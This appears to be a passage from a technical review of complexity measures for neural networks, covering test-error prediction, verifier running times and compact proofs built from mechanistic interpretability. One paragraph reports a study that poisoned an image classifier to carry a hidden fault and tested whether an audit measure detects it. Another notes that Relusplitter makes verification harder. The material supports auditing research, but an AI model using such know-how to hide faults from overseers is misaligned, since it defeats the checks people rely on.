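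The result depended on a good compressor. Compressing the raw weights gave a nearly flat line. Rounding the weights first gave estimates about twice as large as those of the full method, which also simplifies the weight matrices. For networks regularised only by weight decay, rounding alone did not show the rise and fall on addition and subtraction. The main results come from networks trained with an added penalty that favours simple weight matrices, which the full method compresses best. Some of the fall may therefore be due to this penalty rather than to the networks discovering the rule.

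Bakhtiarifard and colleagues ran a similar experiment with arithmetic modulo 97. Their network fitted the training data within a few epochs but took about 1,000 to generalise. QuBD stayed high until the network generalised, then fell and kept falling. It did not rise at first, as expected, because it gives random starting weights the highest score. In a separate experiment with images of clothing, QuBD rose when a network began to overfit.

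The two methods therefore give different results for the start of training, but both show complexity falling when a general rule replaces memorisation. There is no reason to expect the LLC or description length of the Pythia models to fall in the same way, because human text has no short rule that covers every case, as modular arithmetic does, and a language model can keep learning new facts and exceptions.

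### Degrees of freedom in small networks

Zhou and Landsittel applied three effective parameter counts to the same small networks, which learn to predict a yes-or-no outcome from 200 examples. Generalized degrees of freedom measure how far predictions move when labels change. The cross-validation count is the drop in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability given to the correct labels) from training examples to held-out examples. The likelihood-ratio count is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model that ignores the inputs, averaged over datasets whose inputs are irrelevant to the outcome. The figures below are for datasets of this kind and networks trained with weak weight decay.

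| Inputs | Hidden units | Parameters | Likelihood ratio | Generalized degrees of freedom | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 2 | 9 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 39 | 36 | 56 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 219 | 178 | 404 |

Two binary inputs have only four combinations, so the network can make at most four different predictions however many hidden units it has. All three counts reflect this limit, while the parameter count more than quadruples. With eight continuous inputs the counts diverge, and for the larger network all three exceed the number of parameters. The cross-validation count also exceeds the number of examples, because a network that has memorised random labels makes confident mistakes on held-out examples, which log-likelihood penalises heavily.

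Stronger weight decay and generating the labels from a network of the same form as the one being trained both brought the counts closer together. The second change usually raised the generalized degrees of freedom and lowered the cross-validation count. The measures are therefore most likely to give different values for networks that have overfitted.

### Predicting test error

Researchers have most often judged complexity measures by how well they predict generalisation, meaning performance on data outside the training set. In the largest early comparison, published in 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues computed more than 40 measures for over 10,000 convolutional networks. They compared networks that differed in one training choice, such as width, depth or learning rate, and checked whether the network with the higher score also generalised worse. Measures of how sharply the loss rises around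 the trained weights did best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some tended to rank networks in the wrong order.

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in 2020 that averages can hide systematic failures. A measure that is right for 95% of pairs differing in width and 20% of pairs differing in learning rate averages 57.5%, but it is worse than guessing for choosing a learning rate. They instead scored each measure by its worst result over many such settings, and none did better than a coin toss. The worst result is more relevant than the average to anyone applying a measure to a network trained in an unfamiliar way.

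In *Neural Complexity Measures*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to predict the gap between the first network's training and test loss from the first network's inputs and outputs, instead of designing a measure by hand. On a toy problem of fitting sine curves, the predictions matched the true gaps with an R² of 0.96. The method works with networks of different architectures, but its output is a prediction of the gap and has no separate meaning as a measure of complexity.

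A related dispute concerns double descent, in which a network's test error may fall as the network gets wider, rise to a peak near the point where it can just fit all the training data, and then fall again. The parameter count rises throughout, so it cannot explain the second fall. In 2020 experiments on image classifiers, Maddox and colleagues found that among networks wide enough to fit the training data, effective dimensionality fell along with the test loss as width increased, so the wider networks were simpler by this measure.

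In 2023, Alicia Curth and colleagues questioned whether double descent should be plotted against the parameter count. They studied linear regression, decision trees and boosting (adding up many small models), and found that the classic experiments had added parameters in two different ways. With trees, for example, the experimenters first enlarged a single tree and then averaged more and more trees, and test error began its second fall when they switched. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against an effective parameter count instead, the curves returned to the traditional U shape.

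Their count applies to models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. It is the number of training examples, n, times the average, over new inputs, of the sum of the squared weights. As with generalized degrees of freedom, a model that always predicts the mean label scores 1, and one that copies the label of the nearest training example scores n. Using new inputs matters because, on the training inputs, every model that reproduces the labels exactly scores n, however smooth its predictions are elsewhere. Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks, so their results do not refute those of Maddox and colleagues. Both groups reject the parameter count as the measure of complexity.

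More recent work has done more to add new measures than to establish which ones are reliable. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues found that QuBD fell as test accuracy improved, but they improved accuracy by giving the networks more training data, which may have caused both changes. They did not run a worst-case test of QuBD like that of Dziugaite and colleagues.

A measure that predicts test error may not predict how hard a network is to inspect. Test error is an average over typical inputs, whereas verification concerns every input in a set and an audit may concern one rare trigger. Relusplitter, for instance, makes a network harder to verify but leaves its test error unchanged. None of the experiments described here recorded a solver's running time, an auditor's success or how much effort it took to explain a network.

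The experiment closest to an audit is by Scherlis and Belrose, who compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They "poisoned" one by rewarding it during training for errors on a separate set of images. Both versions did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one ended with a smaller local volume, even when the measurement used only those images. The measurement therefore detected a fault that was not visible in the network's behaviour on the same images. However, the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and the order reversed only at around step 30,000. An auditor would also usually have only the suspect network, without a clean version for comparison. In addition, this fault harmed performance on ordinary test images, which a well-hidden fault might not do.

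## Verification runs

Verification is the easiest of the three tasks to study because a computer can record how long each attempt takes. The most informative records come from complete verifiers, which always find either a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are faster but leave some tasks undecided however long they run.

### How a complete verifier works

Most leading complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier starts from the allowed range of each input and works forward through the layers, calculating lower and upper bounds on the sum that enters each ReLU. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, treats every term as independent. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, it gives 2a − b a range of −1 to 2.

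The verifier replaces a ReLU with zero if the sum entering it can never be positive, and with the identity if the sum can never be negative. Both replacements are linear, so only the unstable neurons, whose sums can take either sign, still cause difficulty. The verifier picks one of them and splits the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off. With U unstable neurons there are up to 2^U cases, and a linear program can settle each one. After every split the verifier recalculates its bounds, and it drops a case as soon as the bounds prove the property or show that the case cannot occur.

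For example, the two-neuron network for |x| computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The property to verify is that its output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The inputs to both ReLUs range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. Each can output up to 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron. If it is on, x is between 0 and 1, the other neuron must be off, and the output is at most 1. If it is off, x is between −1 and 0, and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. This proves the property with two cases, although two unstable neurons have four on-off patterns.

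Better bounds can make even this split unnecessary. If the sum z entering an unstable ReLU ranges from l to u, the ReLU's output never rises above the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Here that gives max(0, x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The two right-hand sides add up to 1, which proves the property. Tighter bounds take longer to calculate, so every verifier must balance time spent on bounds against time spent on splitting.

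Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, hand the splitting to a general-purpose optimiser. Each unstable neuron with output y gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the straight-line bound. The optimiser solves this easier version first and splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1 only where necessary.

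### One architecture with two running times

Tjeng and colleagues then ran the clearest controlled comparison of verification times. For classifiers of handwritten digits, they tested whether changing every pixel of a test image by up to 10% of the brightness range could alter the label. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and others certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The figures are averages over test images.

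| Network and training | Total ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Wrong labels ruled out by bounds | Cases searched | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 750 | 136 |
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 46 |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 87 | 3.7 |
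| One layer of 500, certified by another method | 500 | 298 | 0 | 4,641 | 312 |

The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, and so the same parameter count, VC dimension and worst-case bounds, but one took 39 times as long to verify as the other. The network with 48,064 ReLUs took a third as long as the slower of these two, and the slowest network overall had only 500 ReLUs.

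The number of unstable neurons, U, predicts the work better than the total number of neurons, but 2^U is far too large to be a useful estimate. For the two small convolutional networks, 2^U is about 10^36 and 10^164, while the search covered an average of 1.9 and 750 cases. In both networks, the bounds settled the question for most images without splitting, and a minority of hard images accounted for nearly all of the search.

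The averages also combine time spent calculating bounds with time spent on search. For the quickest network, Tjeng and colleagues report 3.44 seconds on bounds and 0.08 on search. Times for easy networks therefore mostly measure the calculation of bounds, which takes longer for larger networks. For hard networks, the times are too low because the verifier stopped after 1,200 seconds, a limit it reached on 16% of images for the network with 500 ReLUs.

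That network is also an exception to the rule that more unstable neurons mean more time. It had 298 unstable neurons, and two networks with more were quicker to verify. It probably took longer because the bounds never ruled out any of the nine wrong labels, so the search had to deal with all of them. A CIFAR-10 network had 1,906 unstable ReLUs out of 107,496 but took only 15 seconds on average, although for smaller pixel changes. It also misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, which may have left the verifier little to prove.

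Changes to the verifier affected verification time more than the difference between the two small networks did. In one test, Tjeng and colleagues replaced the separate lower and upper bounds on each neuron with a single symmetric bound, so that a range of −1 to 10 became −10 to 10. The average time for the network that was quickest to verify rose from 3.5 to 4,598 seconds. Switching from a commercial optimiser to a free one raised that network's average from 3.5 to 36 seconds.

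### Training networks to be easier to verify

A correlation between unstable neurons and time could come from something else that differs between the networks. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, tested the link by changing the number of unstable neurons deliberately. They added a penalty to the training loss for every ReLU:

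−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, meaning that its lower bound l and upper bound u have opposite signs. Bounds of −2 and 2 give a penalty of 0.995, and bounds of 1 and 2 give −0.995. The penalty is smooth, so ordinary training can reduce it, unlike a plain count of unstable neurons.

A digit classifier trained with a heavy penalty had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without the penalty, and verification was 65 times faster, but test accuracy was one percentage point lower. Xiao and colleagues used lighter penalties for their main comparison on digits, and also ran experiments on CIFAR-10. An image counts as proved in the table if the verifier showed within 120 seconds that no allowed change could make the network misclassify it.

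| Images and allowed pixel change | Test accuracy without penalty | Test accuracy with penalty | Images proved without penalty | Images proved with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| Digits, 0.2 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.6% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7% | 40.5% | 7.1% | 20.3% |

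Accuracy barely fell on digits but dropped by ten points in the hardest CIFAR-10 setting. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons. The speed-ups were also smaller on CIFAR-10, at 1.6 to 3.7 times compared with 4 to 13 times on digits.

The share of images proved robust is a lower bound on the share that are robust, and the share on which a strong attack fails is an upper bound. In the hardest CIFAR-10 setting, these bounds were 7.1% and 31.3% for the network trained without the penalty, and 20.3% and 26.8% for the network trained with it. The penalty may therefore have made the network less robust while making its robustness much easier to prove.

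Verification was also difficult because the networks had many nonzero weights, which gave the optimiser more variables to handle. Xiao and colleagues therefore reduced the number of these weights before adding their penalty on unstable neurons. With adversarial training alone, the verifier proved robustness for 19 of the first 100 digit images, with a limit of one hour each. After they penalised the size of weights and removed those close to zero, it proved robustness for 89% of all 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each. Accuracy fell by less than 0.2 percentage points.

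Tjeng and colleagues had seen a similar effect in their network with 500 ReLUs. Setting the smallest 80% of weights in one layer and 25% in the other to zero cut the average verification time from 312 to 70 seconds and raised the test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The number of nonzero weights may therefore predict verification time better than the total parameter count does, at least among versions of one network.

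Both interventions also change the function the network computes, so they do not fully isolate the effect of stability. Relusplitter, by contrast, makes verification harder by adding unstable neurons without changing the function.

### The 2025 competition

Verifiers have improved considerably since these experiments. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from 275 parameters in a drone controller to 138 million in an image classifier. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds calculated on graphics processors. The table gives its results on 13 of the 16 benchmarks in the main track, ordered by the size of the largest network.

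| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (safety of controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logic formulas) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% |
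| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Dist Shift (distorted digits) | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 | 100% |
| CORA (image classification) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| MalBeWare (malware detection) | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (image classification) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
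| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 100% |
| cGAN (generated road images) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |

Parameter count does not predict the share of tasks that α,β-CROWN solved. The verifier solved every task in the two benchmarks with the largest networks, and its lowest share was on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The number of inputs is a somewhat better predictor. α,β-CROWN solved every task in the benchmarks with at most 800 inputs, but left some unsolved in three of the four benchmarks with more inputs. This fits the theorems in which running time depends heavily on input dimension.

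The exceptions show why input dimension is not enough either. MetaRoom has the most inputs in the table (5,376), but its tasks allow only the pixel changes caused by tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. The verifier therefore has to cover only a very small region.

The choice of tasks also affects these percentages. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that a simple bounding method could verify, so the 64.5% covers only the harder images. Time limits also differ, from 20 seconds per task for safeNLP to about two minutes for ACAS Xu. The table is therefore weak evidence about what makes networks hard to verify in general. CORA could have provided a better comparison, because it uses one architecture trained in three ways on three datasets, but the results table combines the results for all nine networks.

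Comparing one tool's results across benchmarks avoids some of these problems and also shows that small networks can be hard to verify. PyRAT, which finished third, solved every task in cGAN and MetaRoom but only 8 of the 12 in cersyve, whose networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. The cersyve properties must hold for every state the controlled system could be in, not just for inputs close to one example. α,β-CROWN solved all 12. Its developers had just added Clip-and-Verify, a method that discards parts of the input region where the property is already proved. They report that it can more than halve both the problem size and the running time for networks that certify a controller's stability.

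SAT ReLU turns logic formulas into networks, much as the proofs of NP-hardness do. Three tools solved all 100 tasks, so a network from an NP-hard family is evidently not always hard for a good solver. PyRAT found a counterexample in all 50 networks that had one but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs that none existed, so finding a counterexample can be much easier than proving there is none.

The ACAS Xu results show that the same network can become much easier to verify. Some of the original runs took days or never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task.

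A tool's share of solved tasks can also include wrong results. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200 tasks, the highest total. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same tasks, so the two tools' results must have conflicted on at least 19. NNV can fall back on a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues counted 19 of NNV's results as wrong when they allowed for small rounding differences in checking counterexamples.

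### A profile of difficulty

Several more specific quantities together might be a better guide to verification difficulty than network size. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* proposes a Difficulty Profile with five components that can be estimated without running a verifier. The components rely on the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The property being verified holds if the margin stays positive throughout the input region.

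- **Minimum margin:** the smallest margin found at a sample of points in the region.
- **Relative gap:** the minimum margin minus the lower bound from interval arithmetic, divided by the size of the minimum margin. A large gap means that the bounds are loose.
- **Unstable fraction:** the share of neurons that are unstable under interval arithmetic.
- **Local-region complexity:** the logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients of the margin at the sampled points. In a ReLU network, each linear piece has one gradient.
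- **Effective gradient dimension:** the number of inputs to which the margin is sensitive. For a gradient g it is (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)² / (g₁² + g₂² + …), averaged over the sample. A gradient of (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 9/3 = 3, and (1, 0, 0, 0) gives 1.

The network for |x| has no labels, but we can use the property's limit minus the network's output as its margin. The following table gives the network's profile for three tasks, assuming that the sample includes the ends of the input range.

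| Input range | Property | Minimum margin | Relative gap | Unstable fraction | Local-region complexity | Gradient dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | output at most 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | output at most 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | output at most 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Interval arithmetic fails on the first task but proves the other two immediately, even though all three use the same weights. Changing the property alters the margin and the gap, while changing the input range alters both of these and also the unstable fraction and the number of local regions.

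The paper tests the profile on 225 tasks constructed to make the property true, and on 120 existing tasks. Each of the five verifiers had ten minutes per constructed task. α,β-CROWN proved 193 of them, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 102. Some tasks went unproved because a tool did not support the network's architecture. Three of the tools also reported false counterexamples, eight in all.

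One set of tasks shows that a large network can be easy to verify. Each network begins with a layer that computes t + max(0, α − x) + max(0, x − β) for each input x. This equals the constant t whenever x lies between α and β, and the tasks allow only such inputs. The later layers therefore receive constant values, so the network's output is constant no matter how large those layers are. The tasks had up to 50 further layers, and four of the verifiers solved all of the tasks in about five seconds on average.

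Another experiment used networks that raise weighted sums to a power instead of using ReLUs, and tasks with input regions close to the boundary between two labels. α,β-CROWN's running time stayed between 6 and 8 seconds as the width increased from 50 to 500 neurons. Reducing the distance to a known boundary point from 0.005 to 0.0001 made the verifier time out on four of five tasks. Each setting had only five tasks, but distance had a much larger effect than width.

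The components also interact, since the unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small. This may be because, when the margin depends on only a few inputs, the verifier can divide up their ranges and settle many neurons at once. In the existing benchmark oval21, seven tasks were each proved by at most two of the five verifiers, and all seven had a gradient dimension above 1,000. In a benchmark of digit classifiers, the last 16 tasks on the list stood out instead for their relative gaps of at least 200,000, which suggest that loose bounds were the main obstacle.

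The evidence for the profile is still preliminary. The team tried many other candidate measures and dropped most of them because they correlated poorly with running times or timeouts, or duplicated a component already in the profile. The team rejected parameter count because it does not separate easy large networks from hard small ones. But the paper reports no test of whether the profile predicts difficulty on tasks and networks that were not used to devise it, and most of its tasks use artificial networks.

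### From one task to a score for a network

The number of unstable neurons has some of the qualities of a good complexity measure. It takes little compute to estimate, changes with training, and stays the same when a layer is rescaled by a positive factor. But copying an unstable neuron raises the count, even though the copy adds no real cases. The count also depends on how the verifier calculates its bounds. Xiao and colleagues found that plain interval arithmetic overestimated the count by 128.5% in the third layer of their digit classifiers.

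The number of unstable neurons is defined only for a specified input region. Tjeng and colleagues varied the region for three of their digit classifiers. In the small convolutional network with certified training, the count jumped once the allowed pixel change passed 0.102, just beyond the 0.1 for which the network was trained. There was no such jump in the other two networks. A ranking of networks by this count at 0.1 may therefore not hold at 0.15.

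A single verification score for a network has to be an average over a stated set of properties and regions, obtained with a stated verifier. Such a score can help someone choose between two classifiers for the same job. It may not help a user who needs to prove different properties, and a better verifier could change the ranking.

The learning coefficient and the description length of the weights each have one value for a network, whatever the property being verified. They cannot distinguish the three tasks for the |x| network, so at best they could predict an average of this kind. None of these solver studies computed either measure, so they provide no evidence that either would predict better than a count of unstable neurons, or even the parameter count.

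Even for a fixed network, property and region, a verifier can run for a long time when a short proof exists. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* includes 46 tasks in which the correct label's score is a positive constant plus an average of terms of the form max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c), with b greater than c, and every other score is zero. A ReLU's output never falls as its input rises, so no term is negative and the correct label has the highest score for every possible image. Despite this short proof, no verifier completed more than 36 of the 46 tasks within ten minutes each, because bounding the two ReLUs in a term separately ignores that they share the same s.

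## Proof length in a reverse-engineered network

Some of the tasks that the solvers could not complete have short proofs because the people who built the networks knew why the property holds. With a trained network, someone first has to work out how it operates. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for a small transformer and measured how much their understanding shortened the proofs. A good explanation should let a proof skip cases it would otherwise have to check one by one.

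Gross and colleagues proved a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas solver-based verification usually covers a small region around one input. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given any weights for this architecture, never outputs a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that program on the actual weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

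### The network and its mechanism

The network is trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, few enough to check them all. It is a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no multi-layer perceptron. The stated layer sizes give 8,320 weights: 2,048 for reading the tokens, 128 for their positions, 4,096 in the attention head and 2,048 for the output. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They worked out the mechanism on one copy, then checked that its main features were present in the others.

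The network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The attention head gives each of the four tokens a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' contributions. Raising a token by 1 raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight relative to the other tokens' weights by about 3.4. For the input 31, 20, 20, 20, the largest token gets nearly all the weight. For 31, 30, 30, 30, it gets only about 53%, and the three smaller tokens share the rest.

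The copying step turns attention to a number into a high output score for that number. It is reliable for numbers above about 6, and only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of smaller numbers. The last token also has a small effect on the output that bypasses the attention head, and the order of the tokens has a small effect too.

### Trading accuracy for length

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, one "cubic" strategy and 100 "sub-cubic" ones. "Cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the running time grows with the number of possible tokens, which is 64 here. The table gives averages over the 151 copies.

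| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% | 2^13 |
| Same, with a cruder error bound | 2^21 | 0.0003% | 2^13 |

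Brute force runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and uses no understanding at all.

The cubic strategy uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must be right on a mixed input if it is right on a set of simpler inputs, each with the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number. To cover 50, 20, 7, 31, for example, the program checks inputs such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. This leaves about 87,000 combinations of largest, last and third number to check, with a few variants of each. The program also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers. It counts every input it cannot prove correct as an error, so the proved accuracy is below the true accuracy.

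Sub-cubic strategies avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Since small tokens get little attention, the program can group all tokens well below the largest and assume the worst case among them. It can also assume the worst possible direct effect of the last token instead of calculating it for each case. These shortcuts reduce the work to about 2 million operations, but they treat many correct answers as possible errors.

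The averaging trick shows how much a proof's handling of such worst cases matters. Suppose the program needs the minimum of f(y) + g(y, z), where f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1. Depending on z, g is 0 or −1 when y = 0, and −10 or −11 when y = 1. The true minimum is −1. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because the two minima occur at different values of y. The trick first adds the average of g for each y to f and subtracts it from g. The new f is always −0.5 and the new g has a minimum of −0.5, so minimising them separately gives the correct total of −1. In the table, this trick doubles the proved accuracy with a proof of about the same length.

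These shortcuts help more as the number of inputs grows. Gross and colleagues also trained 604 networks on longer sequences or larger ranges of numbers. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic strategy proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

### Unexplained dimensionality

The table's last column, unexplained dimensionality, is an attempt to measure how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free values needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Any part the proof treats as a black box counts as a lookup table, with one value for each output on each possible input. For instance, a black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers has 128 dimensions.

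Brute force treats the whole network as one black box, with 64⁴ inputs and a score for each of 64 possible answers. That makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions, or about 1.07 billion, roughly 130,000 times the number of weights. The figure is so high because a lookup table lists every score separately, even though the same few weights produce them all.

The cubic strategy breaks the network into five smaller tables. The tables for the attention scores between tokens, the copying step and the direct path have 64 × 64 entries each, and the two tables for the effects of position have 256 each. The total is 12,800, or 2^14 to the nearest power of two. It stays the same however many inputs the tables cover, except that the position tables grow slightly for longer sequences.

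Even the sub-cubic proofs leave between about 4,000 and 8,000 dimensions unexplained, in a network of 8,320 weights. The copying step alone accounts for 4,096 of these, and Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to bound it without calculating the whole table. The proofs still need thousands of numbers that the researchers' one-sentence explanation in plain language does not supply.

Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. This correlation is partly built in, since a proof that treats more of the network as lookup tables generally has more entries to calculate. Unexplained dimensionality depends on the proof strategy and the architecture, so it is the same for all 151 copies and can't be used to rank them. The copies differ in the accuracy that a given strategy can prove.

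Those differences reflect how well the explanation fits each copy. Some strategies assume that a token's attention score depends only on its own size, and copies that came closer to this tended to have higher proved accuracy. In the clearest case, this accounted for 41% of the variation between copies. Across strategies, however, those that rely more on the explanation tend to prove lower accuracy, because they also discard more detail.

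### Errors that compound

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Their product is very close to the simple pattern in the explanation, with a leading component about 620 times larger than the next. The program can avoid multiplying the matrices by simplifying each one separately, but the error bound must then allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way. This bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proved accuracy becomes trivial.

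Depth makes this worse. Suppose 100 errors of size 1, with random signs, add up at each neuron of a layer. The total is typically about 10, and at worst 100. If 100 such neurons feed each neuron in the next layer in the same way, the typical error there is about 100 and the worst case is 10,000. After ten layers, the worst case is ten billion times the typical error. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can show that the errors partly cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

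### Group operations and modular addition

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to decide between competing explanations of one kind of network. In their main task, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

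Earlier researchers had explained such networks in two different ways. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounts for both sets of observations, in which each neuron corresponds to a pair of points from a symmetrical arrangement, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. If a network followed this pattern exactly, the margin between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score would be the same for all 14,400 input pairs, so one run would be enough to check it. The proof program builds this idealised network, calculates the margin, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. It counts a pair as correct if the margin is larger than that bound.

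They trained 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half did not fit the explanation, for example because some of the required neuron pairs were missing. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave an accuracy bound of 0% for all 100 networks.

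A bound of zero is hard to interpret, though. Wu and colleagues say that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is not strong evidence against it, because the person who turns the explanation into a proof may do so wastefully. But the standard alternative, altering parts of the network and observing the effect, gave encouraging results for the earlier explanation even on a network where that explanation could not be true.

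The networks Gross and colleagues studied have no multi-layer perceptron, the harder part of a transformer to simplify. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses one in transformers trained to add numbers modulo 59. Earlier work had identified what went into the perceptron and what came out, but had relied on trying every input to check the step between them.

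Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. For inputs a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the integral is

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies the rectangle at one value of φ, and the values are spread roughly evenly. The gaps between them and the steepness of the curve limit the error of the approximation, so a program can bound it in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running all 3,481 input pairs. The interpretation also held in 150 further transformers. But the bound concerns the perceptron's output, and the test it had to pass was only that the error be smaller than the quantity itself.

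### What proof length can compare

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it. Compact proofs are less suited to scoring a network. One can compare two networks with the same task and architecture by how much accuracy the same proof strategy establishes for each, but a low score means either that the network is messy or that the explanation is wrong. The shortest known proof also gives only an upper bound on the length needed, just as a compressed file's size gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity.

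The method has been limited to small networks partly because it requires an exact definition of correct behaviour and a nearly complete explanation of the network. Both exist for networks that find a maximum or add numbers. Gross and colleagues leave open whether proofs can scale to larger models, and think this depends largely on whether interpretation can scale. The circuits researchers have found in language models usually reproduce one behaviour approximately and leave out the rest of the network, whose effect a proof would have to bound.

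### Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long term. It proposes replacing them with heuristic explanations, which estimate a quantity by assuming that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can turn out to be wrong. Mathematicians already reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the sensible estimate until someone finds a pattern.

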